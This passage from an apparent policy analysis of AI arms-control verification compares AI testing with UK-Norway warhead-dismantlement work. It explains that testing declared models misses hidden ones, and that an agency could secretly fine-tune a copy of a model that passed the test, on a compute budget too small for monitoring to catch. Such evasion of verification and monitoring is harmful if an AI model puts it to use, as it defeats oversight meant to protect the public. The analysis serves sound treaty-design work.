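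Britain and Norway began similar work in 2007, after Britain offered to cooperate with other countries. Hoibraten (2011) calls it the first collaboration of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Britain was not allowed to share weapon secrets and Norway was not allowed to learn them, so they needed methods that would not reveal any. They chose to begin with the task they considered easiest, dismantling a single warhead. According to the UK government, they completed two exercises in which one fictional country invited another to verify the dismantling of a fictional type of warhead. The work also covered *managed access*, the rules for escorting inspectors through secret sites. The UK-Norway Initiative (2015) later added research on how inspectors come to have confidence in a verification process.

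The UK-Norway Initiative (2012) described its aim as tools for "possible future use", and no treaty that would use them has followed. The United States and Britain have gone further together, but they can exchange classified weapons information under a 1958 agreement (U.S. Department of Energy, 2017), and the United States and China have no comparable agreement.

Both programmes suggest that political backing must come first, especially the Trilateral Initiative, which lost that backing while the technical work was going well. They provide less evidence on whether an information barrier would convince a suspicious government in a dispute, because nobody has tried it. The host would fear that the instrument leaked secrets, and the inspectors would fear that the host had rigged it to show "yes".

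AI verification would also be harder in one respect. Dismantling a warhead leaves a country with one fewer, but a developer that submits a model for testing can keep any number of copies and train one of them further soon afterward.

### Models that nobody declares

Every method described so far starts with a model that a developer has submitted. Baker and colleagues note that testing public AI products would miss large private uses, such as cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns or unsafe research. Fingerprints, enclaves and mathematical proofs would miss them too, because nobody would submit the models.

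How much this matters depends on the treaty's purpose. If the two governments mainly want to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and criminals, the rule can cover models that companies release. Anyone can download an open-weight model and compare its fingerprint with the one on the test record, so most of the verification would need only a shared test and a fingerprint. For closed products, inspectors would also need to check what is running in the data centre, but they would know which product to look at.

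If each government is instead afraid of the other's secret hacking tools, a shared test does little to reassure either one. An intelligence agency could copy a declared model that passed the test and train the copy on successful attacks. For the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, 100 H100 chips running at 40% of full speed could do this in about 18 days, which is too small a job for compute monitoring to catch reliably. The original model would still pass every later test, and its fingerprint would still match.

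Governments would have to rely on chip counts, whistleblowers and their own spies to find hidden models, and better evaluations would not improve any of these. A shared test would become useful once inspectors had found a hidden model and gained access to it. The two governments would then have an agreed way to tell whether the model broke the limit, instead of arguing about the test harness.
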